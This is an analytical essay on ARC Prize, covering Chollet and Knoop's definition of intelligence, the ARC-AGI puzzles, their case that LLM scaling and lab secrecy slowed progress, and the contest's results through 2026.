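# ARC Prize's theory of change: Chollet and Knoop on scaling language models and the need for new ideas

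## What Chollet and Knoop mean by AGI, and how ARC-AGI tests it

François Chollet, an AI researcher who worked at Google in 2024, created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks. Mike Knoop co-founded Zapier, a company that sells software for automating office work. On 11 June 2024 they launched ARC Prize, a public competition with a little over $1 million in prize money for an open-source program that could solve ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles Chollet had published in 2019. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human intelligence, though people define it in incompatible ways. A day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) said it aimed to make the public more aware of progress towards AGI, or the lack of it, and to get more researchers working on new ideas again. This plan makes sense only if the puzzles are relevant to AGI,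 and the founders' argument for their relevance relies on a particular definition of intelligence.

### The puzzles

An ARC-AGI puzzle, or task, starts with a few pairs of coloured grids. One grid in each pair is an input and the other is the correct output. The solver works out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and applies it to a new input.

*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) contains a simplified example, made up for illustration, with two pairs of input and output grids. Each input shows a blue shape that encloses some background cells. In the output, those cells are yellow and everything else, including a stray red cell, is unchanged. The solver isn't told the rule, which is to fill whatever the blue shape encloses. It then gets a new input with a blue shape of a different size and outline. If the shape encloses, say, six cells, the answer is the same grid with those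 six cells in yellow, and a solver that colours only five of them gets no credit.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the benchmark, includes examples of real tasks. In one, the solver completes a symmetrical pattern. In another, it picks out the object that appears most often, and in a third it extends a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. A task has 3.3 example pairs on average and usually one test input. The solver has to construct the whole output grid, including its height and width. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input, and the prize competition allows two.

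The puzzles deliberately require little knowledge. Chollet restricted them to what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions that people have at birth or acquire very early. It covers the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things act towards goals, that small numbers can be compared and added, and that shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of cats. This is meant to make the test fair, since a puzzle in English would favour whoever had read more English. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, if developers built a lot of knowledge about the test into a system, its score would measure the developers' cleverness instead of the system's intelligence. Chollet admitted that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, and that he may not have captured it correctly.

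Keeping the scored tasks private guards against a different shortcut. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote a program that could solve geometric analogies like those in IQ tests, because he had seen such problems, worked out their abstract form himself and coded the solution. Chollet wanted tasks that were new to the developer as well as to the system, so he published 800 of his original 1,000 and held back 200. The organisers now keep 100 tasks fully private and use another 100 as a "semi-private" set. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (Melanie Mitchell, 2024) explains that they need both sets because commercial models run on their makers' servers, so testing one means sending the tasks there.

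Keeping the tasks secret protects the test only partly. By late 2024, entrants in four competitions had received around 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and each score reveals a little about the tasks. The organisers acknowledged this in their technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). They also found that the 2020 entrants had together solved 49% of the private tasks with variations on brute-force search, although no single entry got past 20%. Much of ARC-AGI-1 could therefore be solved by methods that few people would call intelligent.

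### Skill and intelligence

In his 2019 paper, Chollet objected to AI researchers measuring skill at particular tasks, because developers can give a program skill by writing their own knowledge into it or by training it on enough data. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

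So he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. A fair comparison has to take account of what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it then received, and how far the tasks required it to go beyond that experience (their generalization difficulty). The formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Schematically, each task contributes

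skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and Chollet averages this over all the tasks, giving more weight to those people value more, and over the different courses of training the system might go through. Priors are the share of a task's solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it gets during training, on the same scale. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution still missing if one has the untrained system plus the simplest program that would have done perfectly on the training examples. When the simplest thing that worked in practice also works in the exam, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the total.

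Two hypothetical learners, Ana and Ben, both reach a skill of 0.9 at a new card game. They start with the same priors, 0.2, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both. Ana learns what she needs from one run through the practice hands, which counts as 0.3 of experience. Ben has to go through the same hands several times. The repeats count as further experience because he had not yet absorbed the hands, so his total is 0.8. Ana's result is 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.9, and Ben's is 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.45. Ana is therefore twice as intelligent on this task, even though they play equally well. A program with a winning strategy already written into it might play as well as either of them. But it would start with almost the whole solution, so its generalization difficulty, and therefore its intelligence on this measure, would be close to zero.

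Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, and an ARC-AGI-1 score is simply the share of tasks solved. Chollet controls for experience by giving every solver the same few examples, and he assumes that solvers share the same priors. He does not measure generalization difficulty, and he lists this among the benchmark's weaknesses. The assumption about priors seems reasonable for people but is doubtful for a system that has trained on much of the internet or on thousands of similar puzzles. To the extent that the assumption is wrong, the score becomes a measure of skill.

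Some readers also doubt the definition itself. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker grants that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. Chollet would probably not mind, since he wrote that his definition was meant to be useful for steering research, not to be the "one true" definition.

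By the launch, Chollet was describing the distinction in terms of programs. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a podcast interview released that day, Dwarkesh Patel read him a school maths problem. In a class of 30, a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are some other age? (The answer is 11.) Chollet held that a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, solves this by putting the new numbers into a memorized template and running it. A solver without a template, he argued, has to build a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones, which is much harder. His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts each letter along the alphabet. He said models of the time could handle shifts of three or five, because those are common online, but failed at nine, even though the method is the same.

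Chollet did not think that people always build. In his view, children mostly memorize what they learn in school, and building requires a stock of remembered parts. Someone who sees only a correct answer cannot tell whether it was memorized or built. Patel brought up a Google model that could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after receiving a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. Perhaps it had, but the same explanation could be given for any success unless someone specifies in advance what would count as building.

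Chollet designed ARC-AGI to do that job, since each task is supposed to be new. He conceded to Patel that it does so imperfectly, because a developer who generated hundreds of millions of similar puzzles could score very highly just from their overlap with the test. Another check is to alter a task once a system has solved it. Mitchell recalls a program that had mastered the video game Breakout but played far worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. *PotARCin* (2026) applies a similar idea to ARC-AGI-1 by testing whether a model that solves a task can reuse the rule in closely related ones.

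### If AI did all remote work

Many people instead define AGI by its economic effects. OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In autumn 2024, ARC Prize's home page gave a similar definition, a system that can automate the majority of such work, and labelled it "Consensus but wrong". The founders' own definition was a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve open-ended problems. ARC Prize has also called the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

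Something can do well by one definition and badly by the other. A five-year-old does no economically valuable work but, in Chollet's view, learns new things far more efficiently than language models did in 2024. Conversely, a company might automate a thousand jobs with a thousand separately trained programs, none of which could learn a new job. Anyone planning for mass unemployment has good reason to care about the economic definition, whichever definition better describes intelligence.

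Patel imagined a model trained on the skills captured in screen recordings of every remote worker. The model then does all the remote work, leaving the workers unemployed and producing trillions of dollars of output. He asked whether that would still be memorization, and Chollet said it would. Chollet argued that memorization is enough to automate almost anything as long as the distribution is static, meaning that tomorrow's situations come from the same range as the ones in the training data. In his view, intelligence becomes necessary once there is change, novelty or uncertainty. He had pointed out earlier that many insects live successfully on behaviour that evolution has fixed in their genes, and that humans would too if their world were predictable enough.

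This is hard to fault as a conditional, but it fits poorly with what Chollet had said about ten minutes earlier. He had described software development as a job full of novelty and guessed that an employer would notice a language model in a programmer's place "probably on the first day". Unless he was wrong about that and the jobs turned out to be static, a model that did every remote job for years would have had to keep up with changing products, laws and customers, and so would have shown the adaptability he reserves for intelligence.

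Whether Chollet's answer holds depends largely on who does the adapting. If the model stalls whenever the work changes, and engineers then record new screens and retrain it, the engineers supply the intelligence, as Evans did for his analogy program. Chollet's answer then holds however large the output. If the model copes with the changes itself, from a handful of examples and about as quickly as an employee would, it meets his definition, even though it began by copying recorded skills. The second reading is more natural because Patel specifies "all" remote work, which includes research. The founders wrote on their 2024 home page that without AGI there would never be systems that invent and discover alongside humans. By that standard, a system that did all remote work would have to be AGI.

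Knoop's later account of automation is closer to the engineers' version. Writing for ARC Prize (2025), he judged that AI could now reliably automate a domain if the underlying model had enough knowledge of it and the task supplied feedback that a machine could verify. Gathering the knowledge and building the verifiers was expensive specialist work, so automation would spread as society chose to pay for it, though it could still spread very far. When Patel asked Chollet directly whether most jobs are static, Chollet answered "Potentially" and gave no estimate. Chollet's definition therefore does little to show how much of the economy could do without intelligence, which is what Patel was trying to find out.

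### Three statements of AGI

The founders first described AGI as efficient skill acquisition, and they have since added two other formulations. Chollet wrote one in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), after an OpenAI model had done well on ARC-AGI-1. The other appears in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

| Date | AGI exists when | Comparison with people |
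|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2024 | a system can efficiently acquire new skills (the 2024 wording adds solving open-ended problems) | no stated threshold |
| December 2024 | nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI | only on tasks that people find easy |
| September 2026 | a system can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | on everything people can learn |

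These are not equivalent. In 2019 Chollet treated general intelligence as a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks. He proposed human intelligence as the standard of comparison, so the 2026 wording is consistent with the paper, but it makes matching humans a requirement. A machine could acquire new skills efficiently, in the ordinary sense of the word, and still learn more slowly than people do or over a narrower range.

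The December 2024 wording is better read as a way to recognise AGI than as a definition of it. A system that met the 2026 definition would pass this test, since it would pick up anything that people pick up easily. But a system could pass without meeting the definition. The test uses tasks that ordinary people manage without special training, and a system might handle all of them yet need far more practice than a person to become a competent surgeon. It might also pass only because the people who invent the tasks had run out of ideas. ARC Prize can, however, carry out the test in practice, by making new benchmarks and seeing how AI systems do on them. Knoop repeated the wording in December 2025 and answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AGI had arrived.

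Chollet's 2019 formula measures how efficiently a system uses information, though he mentioned computing power, time, energy and risk as alternatives. In September 2026 ARC Prize counted actions in the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark's third generation, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median tested human on 96% of levels. By that measure the model had surpassed the human baseline on those games, but they are only one family of tasks, and the definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire. The action count also reflects only what a player does during the game, whereas the 2019 formula also divides by everything relevant that the player knew beforehand.

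## Why they said closed labs and language models had slowed progress

Chollet and Knoop put up prize money because they thought AI research had taken a wrong turn. They explained why in the launch interview with Patel, in conversation rather than as a formal argument. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Scaling a large language model (LLM), with more data, parameters and computing power, adds skill but not intelligence.
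2. The leading AI companies have stopped publishing their methods, so other researchers can't build on them.
3. LLMs have absorbed the people and money that other directions needed.
4. Researchers choose benchmarks that existing methods can already move, so they ignored ARC-AGI.

Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years", and that LLMs were "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI".

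Their argument depends most on the premise that making LLMs bigger doesn't make them more intelligent. If it does, the field is funding what works and lost little by ignoring ARC-AGI. Secrecy might still slow progress, but there would be no reason to call LLMs an off-ramp.

### Skill without intelligence

Chollet's main evidence was ARC-AGI. GPT-3 scored zero on the public puzzles in 2020. Four years later, after a great deal of scaling, GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). Chollet thought LLMs failed because each puzzle was unfamiliar. He did not blame the format, because LLMs that had trained on some of the puzzles could solve small variations of them. He also did not think they lacked knowledge, since they had far more of it than the children who find the puzzles easy.

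Patel objected that generalization is a spectrum and that larger models were moving further along it, since GPT-4 could do grade-school maths that GPT-2 could not. Chollet agreed that LLMs generalize to some degree, and that bigger ones learn new patterns from less data because they have more reusable pieces. But he also said that GPT-4 had a wider range of skills than its predecessors and "the same degree of generalization". These statements are compatible under his 2019 definition, which excludes faster learning that comes from having more knowledge. This also makes the premise hard to test, because he could attribute almost any gain from scaling to knowledge.

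Chollet had a theoretical reason for expecting a limit. A neural network is in effect a very complicated curve fitted to data, and he argued that such a curve works only close to the data. Patel asked why the middle layers of an LLM couldn't be searching for programs and combining them. Chollet replied, "Possibly. Why not?", but said that LLMs should then be able to do ARC-AGI, so his theoretical argument ended up depending on their scores.

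The scores support only a narrow version of the premise, about scaling up training on text alone. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, both much newer than GPT-4, still scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, got only 1 or 2% on the same puzzles. The broader version, that nothing built on an LLM could adapt to new puzzles, held for about six months, until an early version of o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. The following month, Chollet wrote in a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that passing the test showed "non-zero fluid intelligence".

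### The Caesar cipher

Chollet's claim that LLMs could handle a Caesar cipher only at common shifts is easier to check. A shift of nine moves each letter nine places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z, so "cat" becomes "ljc". He inferred from failures at unusual shifts like this one that LLMs had memorized particular cases instead of learning the general method.

His observation was broadly right for the models of the time. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had already reported that two LLMs decoded a shift of 13 significantly better than a shift of two. Counting two places is no harder than counting 13, but people on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, then tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts. It got nothing right at most shifts when asked for the answer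 directly, but averaged 32% when the prompt showed it how to work letter by letter.

But they also gave GPT-4 the same problem with numbers in place of letters, and it was almost perfect. It could evidently carry out the general method, but not reliably with letters. With letters, its accuracy fell as the shift grew, then recovered towards 25, which one can decode by moving each letter forward one place. Someone who was counting and sometimes miscounted would show the same pattern. Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which looks like memory. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was partly counting and partly relying on memory, which seems a better reading than Chollet's.

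The claim about nine no longer holds. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested models on common letter strings across all 25 shifts, giving them only a short task description and a request to reason step by step. GPT-4o got 79.5% and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, got 98.4%. Accuracy that high rules out a general failure on unusual shifts.

Familiarity still mattered in other ways. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a likely word. With less likely answers it did better at 13, and its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely strings down to 47% for the least likely. The accuracy of someone following the method mechanically wouldn't depend on whether the answer was a word. *Towards Contamination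 Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o also did worse on nonsense words, even at a shift of three. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so little can be concluded from the results about how much of the effect remains.

In an August 2024 talk, summarised in the forum post *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet attributed apparent progress in weak areas to brittle fixes by human annotators. McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare versions of five tasks, such as making acronyms from first letters and from second letters, and o1 did about equally well on both versions of each. The gap between common and rare versions came back when they made two of the tasks harder. Someone may well have trained o1 on ciphers, but one general improvement with limits seems more likely than five separate fixes.

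### The rare language

Patel's strongest counterexample was that Google's Gemini 1.5 translated Kalamang, a rare language from Indonesian Papua, with a grammar book in its prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the grammar book helped, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model. They scored translations into Kalamang by their overlap with a correct translation, where 100 is a perfect match.

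| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither book nor examples | 11.0 |
| Grammatical explanations only | 22.6 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 33.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 |

So Gemini learned very little from the explanations that it couldn't learn from the examples, which undermines the idea that it studied a grammar and then spoke the language. But this doesn't show that Chollet was right to attribute the translations to a stored template. Gemini could have worked out rules from pairs of examples, as ARC-AGI puzzles require, though a puzzle has about three pairs and the book has more than 1,200.

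Invented languages are a cleaner test because no model can have seen them. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) made up pairs of languages, gave GPT-5 the complete rules and vocabulary, and asked for exact translations. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, and got much worse as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language might need. Some sentences put the object first and the subject last, an order found in under 1% of the world's languages. A model that could only fetch stored templates should have done worse on these, but GPT-5 did not do noticeably worse.

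Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, come closest to separating the effect of scale from other factors. They trained two copies of a small LLM to translate using a dictionary and example sentences in the prompt. One copy learned to imitate correct translations, while the other produced its own and received rewards based on how close they came to the correct ones. On languages from the training set, the imitation-trained copy scored higher, 0.60 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. On five unrelated languages that neither copy had trained on, it scored 0.09, half the original model's score, while the reward-trained copy scored 0.27. That is still poor translation, but both copies were the same size, so the difference came from how they were trained. Chollet was probably right that scale alone wasn't the answer,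 and too pessimistic about what LLMs could learn to do with new material.

### What the labs stopped publishing

Knoop cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Google's on Gemini as evidence of secrecy, saying they contained no technical detail. He repeated the complaint two weeks after the prize's launch in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, and contrasted this secrecy with how LLMs were developed. Over six or seven years, he said, an idea passed from Google to Jacobs University, back to Google and then to OpenAI, with each group building on what the last had published.

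Two reports don't establish a trend, and neither founder offered a count of papers in these interviews. Google still published the Kalamang result and sold access to the model, so researchers in Amsterdam could re-examine the result. According to Knoop, Google withheld how to build such a model. OpenAI also kept details of o1 private. McCoy and colleagues could count the tokens o1 produced while thinking but could not read them, and ARC Prize had to speculate about how o1 and o3 worked.

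In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1, against 20.5% for o1 on its lowest setting. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, it came with a permissive licence and a technical report on the training method. DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, which scored 14% and had learned to reason by trial and error without first imitating human-labelled examples. ARC Prize called the release only "nearly" open source, because DeepSeek had not published a way to recreate the models from scratch. Still, a usable method for building an o1-like model was public about four months after o1-preview came out. Šnajdr and colleagues cite R1 among the work they built on, so university researchers were again using a company's published methods, much as Knoop wanted.

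Many other models now come with open weights, so anyone can download the trained network and modify it. Llama, Gemma and Qwen all appear in the experiments above, and ARC Prize reports that the leading open entry on ARC-AGI-3 in mid-2026 used a small open-source LLM that wrote and ran Python code. For researchers who want to build on LLMs, the complaint about secrecy was much weaker by 2026 than in 2024. It is still fair when companies keep their methods secret, because researchers can't tell from the weights how a model was produced.

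Knoop also told Sequoia that most of the big labs were privately working on new ideas, while it suited them to tell everyone else that scale was enough. If he was right, the labs were already doing some of the exploration that the founders wanted, but in secret. That strengthens the case against secrecy but weakens the claim that LLMs had crowded out all other research.

### People and money

ARC Prize said in its January 2025 analysis that about $20 billion went into new LLM start-ups in 2023 and 2024, compared with about $200 million for new "AGI startups". It didn't give a source for the figures or say which companies it counted in each group, and investment in start-ups is at best a rough guide to what researchers study. Chollet made a looser comparison when he told Patel that a thousand times fewer people worked in AI in 2015 or 2016, yet progress was faster because they explored more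 directions. He did not say how he measured progress.

Even if the $20 billion and $200 million figures are right, LLMs could have received a hundred times as much money without taking any from unusual approaches. Suppose that before the boom, investors put $200 million into unusual approaches and $200 million into everything else, and then $20 billion more arrived for LLMs. The share going to unusual approaches would fall from half to about 1%, but the people working on them would have as much money as before. Unusual approaches would lose out only if some of the new investors, or the researchers they hired, would otherwise have chosen them.

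With researchers this seems quite likely, since a person who spends the week on LLMs can't spend it on something else. But the boom also brought people in, including Knoop, who paid for the prize. He told Patel that in 2022 a paper on getting LLMs to reason step by step surprised him so much that he gave up his executive job at Zapier to do AI research, and that this eventually led him back to ARC-AGI.

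Knoop told Sequoia that the growth of LLMs had also helped by making computing cheaper and teaching many engineers how to build large systems. His example was Ryan Greenblatt's attempt on the public puzzles, which used GPT-4o to generate some 8,000 samples at a cost of about $10,000. Knoop thought this would have been impossible three or four years earlier. Chollet expected a winning program to combine program search with deep learning, and probably with LLMs. If so, some of the money supposedly diverted to LLMs paid for components of the alternative. But Knoop also mentioned new chips designed specifically for transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, and such chips make other approaches relatively more expensive to try.

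### Why few people worked on ARC-AGI

Knoop asked friends and researchers around San Francisco whether they had heard of Chollet and his benchmark, ARC-AGI. About nine in ten knew of Chollet, but only one or two in ten knew of ARC-AGI, and perhaps half of those had confused it with other tests called ARC. Chollet said a benchmark becomes popular after one group makes a breakthrough on it and others try to beat them, and that this had not happened with ARC-AGI because it was too hard.

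This is plausible, though Knoop gave other reasons at the same time: the puzzles looked like a toy, and researchers had plenty of other benchmarks. Attention did grow once there was a large prize. An earlier contest drew about 300 teams in 2023, while *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,455 teams in 2025 and 90 papers, nearly twice as many papers as the year before. But the prize brought both money and publicity, and AI systems were also getting better at the puzzles, so we can't tell from these numbers which explanation was right.

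This neglect is a problem for the rest of the argument. Knoop told Sequoia that ARC-AGI remaining unsolved since 2019 was probably the strongest empirical evidence for Chollet's ideas about intelligence. But a puzzle that few people try to solve can stay unsolved for years without being especially deep. The more ARC-AGI remained unsolved because of neglect, the less we can conclude from that about LLMs.

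### Five to ten years

Chollet's estimate of the setback is the difference between when AGI will arrive and when it would have arrived if OpenAI had kept publishing and never set off the rush into LLMs. It assumes that researchers would have used their freedom to find whatever was missing. He gave no calculation, and nobody can confirm the figure because nobody can observe that alternative world. If the boom made computing cheaper and brought in people like Knoop, it may even have sped up progress toward AGI.

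AGI's arrival date could still disprove the estimate. The rush began roughly when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so OpenAI cannot have delayed AGI from a date before then. If AGI arrives in mid-2027, a five-year setback would mean that it should have arrived in mid-2022, before the rush that supposedly caused the delay. The low end of the estimate can therefore be right only if AGI arrives in late 2027 or later, and the high end only if it arrives in late 2032 or later.

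Chollet was speaking only a year and a half after ChatGPT came out, so he must also have expected the field to keep pursuing the wrong approach for years. That view is hard to defend given ARC Prize's own January 2025 analysis, which described o3 as the first practical, general system that could adapt to unseen problems. OpenAI developed o3 from its work on LLMs.

That analysis still held that scaling up training on text was not the path to AGI and that the field needed new ideas, but it does not contain the 5-10 year figure or the word "off-ramp". Chollet's remark that same month about non-zero fluid intelligence also softened his view of what LLM-based systems could do, but did not revise the estimate. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), on the technology site TechRadar, repeated the figure in its headline, but it was reprinting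 Chollet's 2024 quotation.

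## How an open prize was meant to redirect research, and what it produced

Chollet and Knoop could pay people to work on something other than scaling language models, though they could not make OpenAI publish its methods or tell investors where to put their money. They expected a large prize to draw attention to ARC-AGI, which would lead people to attempt it. Existing methods failed on the puzzles, so serious entrants would have to try new methods. Winners would publish their solutions, and everyone could start the next year's contest from the best one.

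The founders described the rules to Patel on launch day, and most of the rules serve one of these steps.

| Intended effect | Rule announced in June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Attract attention and attempts | $500,000 for the first team to solve 85% of the private puzzles |
| Keep people trying if nobody reaches 85% | $50,000 for the year's top scores and $50,000 for the best paper |
| Reward efficient methods over big models | No internet access, one older graphics chip, and 12 hours for 100 puzzles |
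| Spread the ideas | No prize money without public release of the solution or paper |
| Start each round from a higher base | A winter break to share the best methods, then a new contest every year until someone publishes a solution that reaches 85% |

The contest would continue even if a company privately solved the puzzles first. Knoop expected it to take years, and promised to raise the prize if the puzzles were still unsolved after three months. By the end of the 2024 contest, the Grand Prize was $600,000 and the paper awards totaled $75,000, according to *ARC Prize 2024*.

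The ban on internet access kept out the models the founders were criticising, such as GPT-4o, which ran only on OpenAI's servers. Patel wanted to know what such models could do on the puzzles with the help of other software. ARC Prize soon added a second leaderboard, without prizes, where entrants could use commercial models and spend up to $10,000, about 1,000 times the computing budget of a contest entry. When ARC Prize announced the contest results in early December 2024, the best score on the second leaderboard was 53.6%, almost the same as the contest winner's 53.5%. The organisers took this as a sign that better algorithms mattered more than computing power. But the two leaderboards used different puzzles, and ARC Prize (2024) warned in its post on the results that the sets might differ in difficulty. Two weeks later, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored much higher on the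 second leaderboard.

### A neural network to guide the search

The rules did not prescribe a method, but Chollet told Patel which one he favoured. He began by contrasting two ways a machine can learn.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program measures how wrong the network's answer is, works out which small changes to the network's parameters would reduce the error, makes them and repeats. This search is efficient because each error shows which way to change the parameters. But it needs a great many examples, and Chollet thinks the trained network works only on cases similar to those examples.

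Discrete program search starts from a list of simple operations, such as rotating a grid or picking out its largest object. It tries combinations of them until one turns every example input into the right output. Two or three examples can be enough to identify the rule, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. Chollet said people working on ARC typically used 100 to 200 operations. With 150 operations, there are about 76 billion (150⁵) chains of five steps. A computer that tested a million chains a second would need 21 hours to test them all, but the contest allowed about seven minutes per puzzle. Testing every chain of six steps would take more than four months.

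Chollet wanted to use neural networks to guide a search over programs. One network would take the puzzle and the program so far as input and predict the most promising next operations. Keeping five operations at each of five steps would leave only 5⁵ = 3,125 chains to test. Another network could estimate whether a partial program was worth continuing. He compared this to chess, where a player uses intuition to choose which moves to consider and then works through them.

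The saving depends on the guide's accuracy. If its five suggestions include the right operation 90% of the time, they include it at all five steps in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵). The guide also needs training, most obviously on a large supply of solved puzzles. So although the hybrid would need few examples of each new puzzle, it might need a lot of general practice beforehand.

### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

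Days after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried something close to this with GPT-4o. His system showed the model a puzzle's examples and had it write thousands of Python programs that might solve the puzzle. The system ran each program on the examples, had GPT-4o debug the most promising failures, and used the programs that fitted best to answer the test input. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, it solved 42% of the public puzzles, compared with 9% when GPT-4o answered directly.

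People who believed in LLMs could point out that Greenblatt had used an ordinary commercial model without further training. GPT-4o's existing training was evidently enough for it to write a correct program for many unfamiliar puzzles, and a better model would presumably need fewer tries. Chollet could reply that both scores came from GPT-4o, so searching and checking produced the gain from 9% to 42%. He had already told Patel that letting an LLM run code was legitimate.

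Both are right about this result, but they disagree about what would improve it. The organisers estimated that a method like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, costing millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. Later systems came close to 85% for far less money. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists one by Jeremy Berman that scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 using Grok-4, a newer LLM, and one by Eric Pang that scored 77.1% at about $2.56 a puzzle. Berman's system wrote its attempts in English and repeatedly revised the best ones, while Pang's built a library of reusable code. Both the models and the searches had improved, so each side could cite these results as support.

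### Three rounds of results

The figures below cover the contest, with the original 2020 competition for comparison. Those up to 2025 appear in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third benchmark. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December.

| Year | Prize pool | Teams | Papers | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20,000 | 913 | no paper prize | about 20% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| 2024 | over $1 million | 1,430 | 47 | 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 |
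| 2025 | $1 million | 1,455 | 90 | 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| 2026 | $2 million | 8,466 | 708 | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2; 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 |

The 2024 winners, the ARChitects, used test-time training. They first trained an LLM to write grids as text. For each new puzzle, their program made variations of the example pairs, such as by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly trained the model on them. The program then used the model to search for likely output grids, abandoning any that became too improbable along the way. Finally, it favoured answers that remained probable when the puzzle was rotated or reflected. Chollet had also proposed a search guided by a neural network, but through programs rather than answers. *ARC Prize 2024* says that his version, in which a specialist network chooses which branches to search, had not yet been tried.

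NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won in 2025 with a larger supply of artificial puzzles and an improved version of the ARChitects' method. Its score of 24% was lower than earlier winning scores only because ARC-AGI-2 is harder. The system cost 20 cents per puzzle to run.

First prize for papers that year went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters, compared with up to four billion in NVARC's main model. It guesses the output grid, updates an internal scratchpad, and uses that to revise the guess, repeating the process up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Third prize went to CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and learns each puzzle from scratch. Chollet and colleagues give its score on ARC-AGI-1 as 20% to 34%.

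In 2026 four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% and so won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The organisers paid Chen about $450,000 in total, including a paper award. The company Tufa Labs won the separate contest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, but nobody claimed that contest's $700,000 Grand Prize.

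### What the money bought

The link between prize money and attention is weaker than the totals suggest. The 2024 prize was 50 times as large as the 2020 prize but attracted only 57% more teams. The 2023 contest offered $100,000, five times the 2020 prize, but drew about a third as many teams as in 2020. The choice of host may have mattered as much as the money. Kaggle, a website with many regular contestants, hosted the 2020 and 2024 competitions, while a Swiss non-profit called Lab42 ran the one in 2023.

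In 2026 the prize pool doubled, but the number of teams grew almost sixfold and the number of papers almost eightfold. Some of that growth is double counting, since the total covers two competitions and Chen and Tufa Labs each entered both. AI had also made it much easier to write an entry or a paper. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger thank Anthropic's Claude models for help with code and research on their 2026 system.

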